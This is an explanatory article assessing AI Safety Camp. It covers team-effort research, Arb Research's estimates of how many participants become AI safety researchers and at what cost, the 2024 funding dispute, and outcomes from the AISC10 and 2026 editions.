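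Steiner's interviewees did not share the worry about working online and tended to think they would prefer it, although they had not tried both formats. He wondered whether this was specific to machine learning projects. People whose jobs or families would have kept them from travelling have an obvious reason to prefer an online camp. The later forms may also make the camp look better than it was, because people who drift away from a team are probably less likely to fill one in. AISC9 had 159 participants, according to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, and the organisers received 44 forms.

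### Research on effort in groups

Many psychology experiments have found social loafing, in which people make less effort in a group than they would alone. In 1993 Steven Karau and Kipling Williams combined the results of 78 studies and found loafing across many kinds of task. In their model, people work hard when they expect their own effort to lead to something they value. That link is weaker in a group, because others may do the work anyway or may waste their contribution.

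Newer work is more favourable to teams. In their meta-analysis, *Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?*, Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier (2021) combined 622 comparisons between effort alone and effort in a team, from samples totalling about 320,000 people. They found no overall effect of teamwork. People worked harder in some teams and less hard in others, depending especially on whether the team could do without their contribution and whether they could compare themselves with teammates. It also mattered whether anyone could evaluate each person's work. In their review, *In field settings group members (often) show effort gains*, Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues argue that psychologists came to see loafing as nearly inevitable partly because they relied so heavily on laboratory experiments. The two papers are not fully independent, because Hüffmeier and Torka worked on both, but the meta-analysis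 is large and was preregistered.

This research supports the camp's basic idea and explains why some of its teams fell apart. *Effort Gains in Occupational Teams* explains why people who believe the result depends on them may work harder than they would alone. They see more point in their work and don't want to let the others down. Those who think the team can manage without them are tempted to leave the work to others. A Prague team had a vague topic and no division of labour, so nobody had a part that the others needed. Leads who assign each person an experiment or a script should do better.

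Torka and colleagues expected loafing to depend on whether a team had formed just for the task and on how meaningful the task was, but neither made a difference in their meta-analysis. The first result is good news for a camp that puts strangers together. Most people who apply to the camp care a great deal about AI safety, and unpaid teams rely heavily on this, but in the meta-analysis caring about the work did not protect a team from loafing.

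In the same study, people reported it when they had worked harder in a team, but not when they had worked less hard. So the Prague participants who described unusually productive days on the camp's forms are somewhat credible, but the organisers cannot infer that everybody worked as hard as they would have alone just because few admitted to working less. Complaints about absent teammates are better evidence of loafing than what people say about themselves.

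Distance probably makes loafing worse, since teammates see less of each other's work. *Visualized Automatic Feedback in Virtual Teams* includes geography among the team characteristics that affect loafing. In a weekly one-hour meeting, teammates can see what each person has done, and Leong's experience suggests that this can be enough for someone who already feels responsible.

Team size raises a harder problem, because members of larger teams may feel less needed. Of the 20 Prague participants who gave an ideal size, 14 chose four people and five chose three. One of them favoured four because somebody would probably drop out. This is sensible planning, but it means the team can do without one of its members. The camp has since moved towards larger teams. AISC10, in 2025, had 156 team members in 31 teams, or about five per team besides the lead, so its leads had to find more separate pieces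 of work for everyone to feel needed.

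## Do participants go on to do more research because of the camp?

AI Safety Camp probably leads some participants into research careers that they would otherwise have missed or started later, but nobody knows how many. The best estimate comes from Arb Research, a consultancy that the organisers commissioned to assess the camp. In January 2024, Arb judged that 5 to 10% of participants become AI safety researchers because of the camp.

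Arb had close ties to the camp. Its directors, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, had both taken part in early editions, and the organisers list Arb among the organisations that grew out of conversations at the camp. Leech stepped back and gave the work to Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp. But Yagudin was Holton's co-author, and Leech was one of the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal. Ellen has acknowledged that these ties are reason enough to treat the findings with some caution.

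### How Arb reached 5 to 10%

Arb surveyed participants from every edition and received 24 replies, a response rate of about 10%. People with very good or very bad experiences are the most likely to answer such a survey, so Arb also looked up the careers of 101 participants in AISC4, AISC5 and AISC6. All three camps were held online, and enough time had passed since then for later work to appear.

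Arb first looked for people who had published nothing before the camp but had since published on AI or AI safety, not counting the camp project or any follow-on work. It found 21 among the 101. Some already had research experience in AI or a related field and might well have published anyway. Excluding them left eight people (7.9%) who had plausibly changed direction after the camp.

In the survey, four of the 24 respondents (17%) said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Eight more said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. If the camp changed nothing for anyone who didn't reply, the pivotal rate falls to four out of 249, or 1.6%. Arb thought 7.9% was the most reasonable estimate and gave a 70% probability that the rate would be between 5 and 10% if the camp continued as it was.

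That range is narrower than the data justify. With only eight cases among 101 people, the usual statistical margin already runs from about 4% to 15%. It is also unclear whether those eight people needed the camp. They applied because they were interested in AI safety, and many beginners publish their first paper within a few years whatever programmes they attend. Holton had expected nearly all participants to be entering the field anyway, and was surprised by how many credited the camp. Comparing participants with rejected applicants would be more convincing. AISC10 alone attracted 405 applications, so there are many to compare, although the applicants whom research leads choose are presumably stronger to begin with.

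The count also leaves out experienced researchers who moved into AI safety from a neighbouring field, people who took jobs that don't involve publishing, and people whose only publications continue their camp project. A team could therefore keep working on its camp project for years without adding anyone to Arb's total.

### The cost of a new researcher

Arb assumed 100 participants a year and used the organisers' proposed budgets, which ranged from $60,000 to $300,000. Each new researcher costs $6,000 if a $60,000 camp turns 10% of its participants into researchers, and $60,000 if a $300,000 camp turns 5% of them into researchers. The headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 comes from the other two combinations, $60,000 at 5% and $300,000 at 10%. At the 1.6% rate, which Arb did not use in this calculation, each new researcher would cost between about $37,000 and $187,000.

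Ellen reported that a later edition, AISC10, actually cost $189,000, including $110,000 for three organisers' salaries and $76,000 for stipends. At Arb's rates, its 156 team members would yield between eight and sixteen new researchers, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $24,000 each. But those rates come from camps held before research leads ran the projects, and nobody has checked whether they still apply.

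For comparison, Arb calculated from the LTFF's records that funding a researcher cost about $80,000 a year and that grants for building skills averaged $53,000 a year. The camp looks cheap beside either figure, but it works with people at an earlier stage, who still need funding afterwards. Arb tentatively concluded that creating a researcher this way is slightly better than funding a typical project, but recognised that more researchers will not help if the field's real shortage is money. Newcomers from the camp must also compete with many other applicants for few places.

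### Effort and lasting contact

Arb's reason for counting new researchers comes from economic models of growth. It treats the output of a research field as a product:

field productivity = number of researchers × effort × productivity × allocation

Arb thought the camp could plausibly increase the number of researchers and improve their effort, productivity and allocation. Effort includes the hours people work, productivity is the quality of what they produce in a given time, and allocation is how well the field matches people to projects. A community might inspire people to work longer hours, for example. But Arb doubted that such a short programme could have a lasting effect on anything except the number of researchers. The other three are also very hard to measure, so Arb ignored them.

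So the assessment does not test whether teams relieve isolation. Arb also assumed that established researchers get no benefit after the camp ends. If someone who had published alone for years found two lasting collaborators there and got twice as much done, Arb would count no effect. But if the camp turned a tenth of its participants into researchers, Arb would count that as a benefit even if they all went on to work alone, as unhappily as Altair or Bussmann did.

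Arb came closest to measuring isolation with two survey questions about contact. The median respondent had interacted with five people from the camp since it ended, and several had interacted with 10 to 15. The median respondent would also feel comfortable contacting five people. Two respondents had started new AI safety collaborations with people they met at the camp, on subjects unrelated to their camp projects. Having five people to write to would have been a great improvement for Möhn in Kagoshima. But the people who answered the survey are probably also those who kept in touch, and an interaction can be anything from a single message to a joint paper.

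### Teams that carried on

Teams that keep working together after the camp are better evidence that it gives participants lasting company. At the end of AISC8, AI Safety Camp reported that most of the fourteen teams were continuing their work. But people often intend to continue when a project ends, so the teams' later publications and funding are more informative.

Linsefors's own team was one of the successes. At the first camp in 2018, James Bell, Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse began studying how reinforcement learners behave when their environment can predict their actions. They finished the paper at the end of 2020, and NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted it for 2021. Three members of an AISC5 team, Robert Klassert, Roland Pihlakas and Ben Smith, wrote about AI systems that balance several objectives. Work from the project continued through the next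 two camps and led to a journal article. Pihlakas, who had first attended AISC2, was working on a related problem with a new team at AISC10.

Three of the four people who studied goal-directedness at AISC4 also went on researching together. One of them, Adam Shimi, was working on the subject before applying, and Ellen thinks Shimi would probably have written about as much without the camp. Even if that is right, Shimi still had two collaborators after the camp ended, so the camp could have reduced isolation considerably while barely changing research output.

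Grants are another sign that a project continued after the camp. Arb counted roughly $600,000 in outside money for follow-on projects, with a median of $20,000 in initial funding. In December 2024 AI Safety Camp put the total at $1.4 million across eleven projects. An AISC8 project on policy for high-risk AI, probably the one that became AI Standards Lab, received $594,000. Another $305,000 went to work on whether anyone can control very advanced AI. Ellen leads that work with the researcher Anders Sandberg and might have pursued it without the camp. These two projects received about two-thirds of the money. The organisers had formed well over a hundred teams by 2025, so few have won substantial funding, though others may have stayed in touch without publishing or applying for anything.

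### The dispute over funding

The value of the camp became a public argument on 24 January 2024, when Remmelt Ellen and Linsefors appealed for money in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. They said they were running AISC9 without funds and would not run a tenth edition on the same terms. They quoted Arb's figure of $12,000 to $30,000 as a preliminary result.

Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, replied the next day that funders had a better than 30% chance of having a good reason for refusing. Kwa had heard from colleagues that the camp used to be good but saw little evidence that it still was. Only two papers on the organisers' fundraising page dated from after 2021, one in what Kwa called a second-tier journal and the other at a conference workshop. Kwa expected MATS, which had become more prestigious, to attract the best applicants. Kwa also questioned Ellen's ability to recognise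 good research, because Ellen had promoted arguments that controlling AI is impossible, which Kwa considered almost certainly worthless.

Kwa objected that the organisers had commissioned Arb's assessment, and that it counted researchers when most of the value in research comes from a few people. Kwa wanted someone to add up the value of everything recent alumni had gone on to produce, but did not have time to do it.

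Linsefors replied that most of the camp's value comes from training, so a list of papers written at the camp leaves out most of what alumni achieve. Hobbhahn, for example, had many publications that were not on the list. Linsefors agreed that a few people matter disproportionately and said the hard question was how much the most successful alumni would have achieved without the camp. Linsefors had asked Arb to interview those alumni about this for a second report. Linsefors recommended MATS to anyone who could get in, but argued that its selection could not be perfect and that some people attend AI Safety Camp first and MATS later.

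The fundraising page listed only eight papers, so six had appeared in the four years to 2021 and two in the next two years. The decline is too small to show much, though eight papers is also a modest output for a programme that had trained about 250 people. Lucius Bushnaq, who works at Apollo Research and had given the camp €5,000, also answered Kwa. Bushnaq had joined AISC6 in 2022 and thought there was "a good chance" of never entering the field without it. By Bushnaq's count, four of the six people on Apollo's interpretability team, which studies how AI models work internally, had attended one of the camps.

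Hobbhahn, another AISC6 participant, said the camp had influenced his decision to go deeper into AI safety, but less than MATS did, and he thought its projects were of lower quality. He still favoured funding it because he guessed that it was about fifty times cheaper than MATS. Linsefors took this to mean the cost per participant, which was $600 to $3,000 at the camp and, Linsefors guessed, around $50,000 at MATS. Peter Barnett, who took part in 2021, found the camp somewhat useful for getting started and thought it was probably good on balance, but worried that badly executed advocacy projects could make people in AI safety look careless.

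The most damaging criticism came from Oliver Habryka, who had assessed the camp for the LTFF. Habryka was happy with the fund's grants to earlier editions, but was unexcited by almost all the research leads and projects proposed for the 2023 edition and thought the leads markedly worse than in past years. Habryka considered funding the few good teams but eventually recommended against funding the camp. If Habryka was right, donors can infer little about the current camp from Arb's figures for AISC4 to AISC6. In the later discussion on AI Safety Camp's fundraising page, Linsefors replied that this was one person's opinion, that the camp had always hosted a wide range of projects, and that Habryka's change of mind came just as money became scarce throughout the field. Bushnaq had looked briefly at the AISC9 projects and thought them no worse on average than those at AISC6, which had established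 mentors.

None of them had compared the later careers of people from the new and old formats. That comparison would do more to settle the question than another opinion about the projects. A project that an expert grantmaker finds dull may still give an isolated person colleagues and deadlines, but a funder who is paying for research has good reason to care more about whether the project is worth doing.

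### Alumni careers

AI Safety Camp claimed in December 2024 that its alumni had gone on to 43 jobs in AI safety and founded ten organisations, including Apollo and AI Safety Support. These totals don't measure the camp's effect, since they include people who would have found such work anyway. Arb thought the camp had probably played only a small part in the career of Rai Pokorny, a Google engineer who later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team. It gave the camp more credit for Fabien Roger, by then at Redwood Research, and Alex Mallen, at EleutherAI. Both were among the eight people who had plausibly changed direction.

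Alumni who estimate the camp's effect on them often say it brought their careers forward. JJ Hepburn, who attended AISC3, helped organise AISC4 and then joined Linsefors at AI Safety Support, says it sped up the move to full-time AI safety work by at least 18 months. Ariel Gil of AI Standards Lab guesses that without the camp, full-time work in the field would have come at least a year later and the European AI standards the group works on would be much weaker. Returning to the subject on the same fundraising page, Bushnaq thought that missing the camp would likely have meant a delay of a year or more, and that never entering the field was only plausible. These estimates may be generous, since they come from the fundraising page. A year's head start is also worth much less than a whole career, and Arb's cost per new researcher does not distinguish between them. At $12,000 to $30,000 per new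 researcher, the camp could still be worth the money if it only brought a good researcher's start forward by a year.

The camp might speed people up by giving them something to show an employer. Of the 20 people who answered Arb's question about this, 14 had mentioned their camp work in later applications, and two of them thought it had been crucial to getting grants or safety jobs. This fits the weight Steiner gave to signalling.

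The camp can also be useful to people who don't continue with research. One participant who commented on the 2024 appeal learned at the camp that policy research was the wrong choice for them, while their research partner became a professional researcher. Both found out whether the work suited them, but only the partner could count as a success in an assessment like Arb's.

### The 2025 and 2026 editions

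In September 2025 AI Safety Camp published a list of what the AISC10 teams had done between January and April. The organisers say the projects led to published papers and grants for further research, and helped some members move into full-time AI safety work, but they give no totals. Many entries describe preliminary results or papers still under review. One team found that GPT-2, an early language model, relies heavily on punctuation marks in its internal processing, and submitted the work to a conference. Another studied how to detect deception from a model's internal activity. The team sent a paper to a workshop about six weeks after starting, kept experimenting, and won free computing time for a follow-up.

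The most encouraging entry for isolated beginners is a project on trust by Abram Demski, an experienced alignment researcher. Demski lectured most weeks and met each of the four students one-on-one. Two of them became co-authors of the paper that sets out Demski's approach, and two were still meeting Demski regularly when the list came out. This is very close to the mentoring Möhn wanted, but few research leads have Demski's experience or would give each member so much time. In another project, the American half of the team worked mainly on individual research and met weekly to discuss it, so they had company and someone to report to without having to agree on a single question.

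Some participants have returned to lead projects. Marcel Mir joined AISC9 soon after finishing a law degree and helped develop a proposal on disclosing AI training data, which the team submitted to the European Union's AI Office. Mir then led a policy project at AISC10 and reported an upcoming move to Brussels to work for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit. Chris Leong, who led an AISC10 team, had won a place on a technical governance fellowship and thought leading the team might have helped, but could not tell how much.

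Projects can also continue past their fixed end dates. Autostructures, an AISC10 project on using AI to build more flexible research tools, recruited again for the 2026 edition, this time as one of three tracks run by the group Groundless Alignment.

Less is known about the results of the 2026 edition. Ananthi Al Ramiah, a team member at AISC10, led a project on designing mass movements for responsible AI. One member of her team, Erik Leklem, was leaving a US government career in national security to work on AI safety full time. In a comment on AI Safety Camp's fundraising page for the next edition, Leklem called the camp a big part of "further activating me" to make the change. The word "further" suggests that Leklem was already moving toward AI safety work, as were eight of the 24 respondents to Arb's survey.
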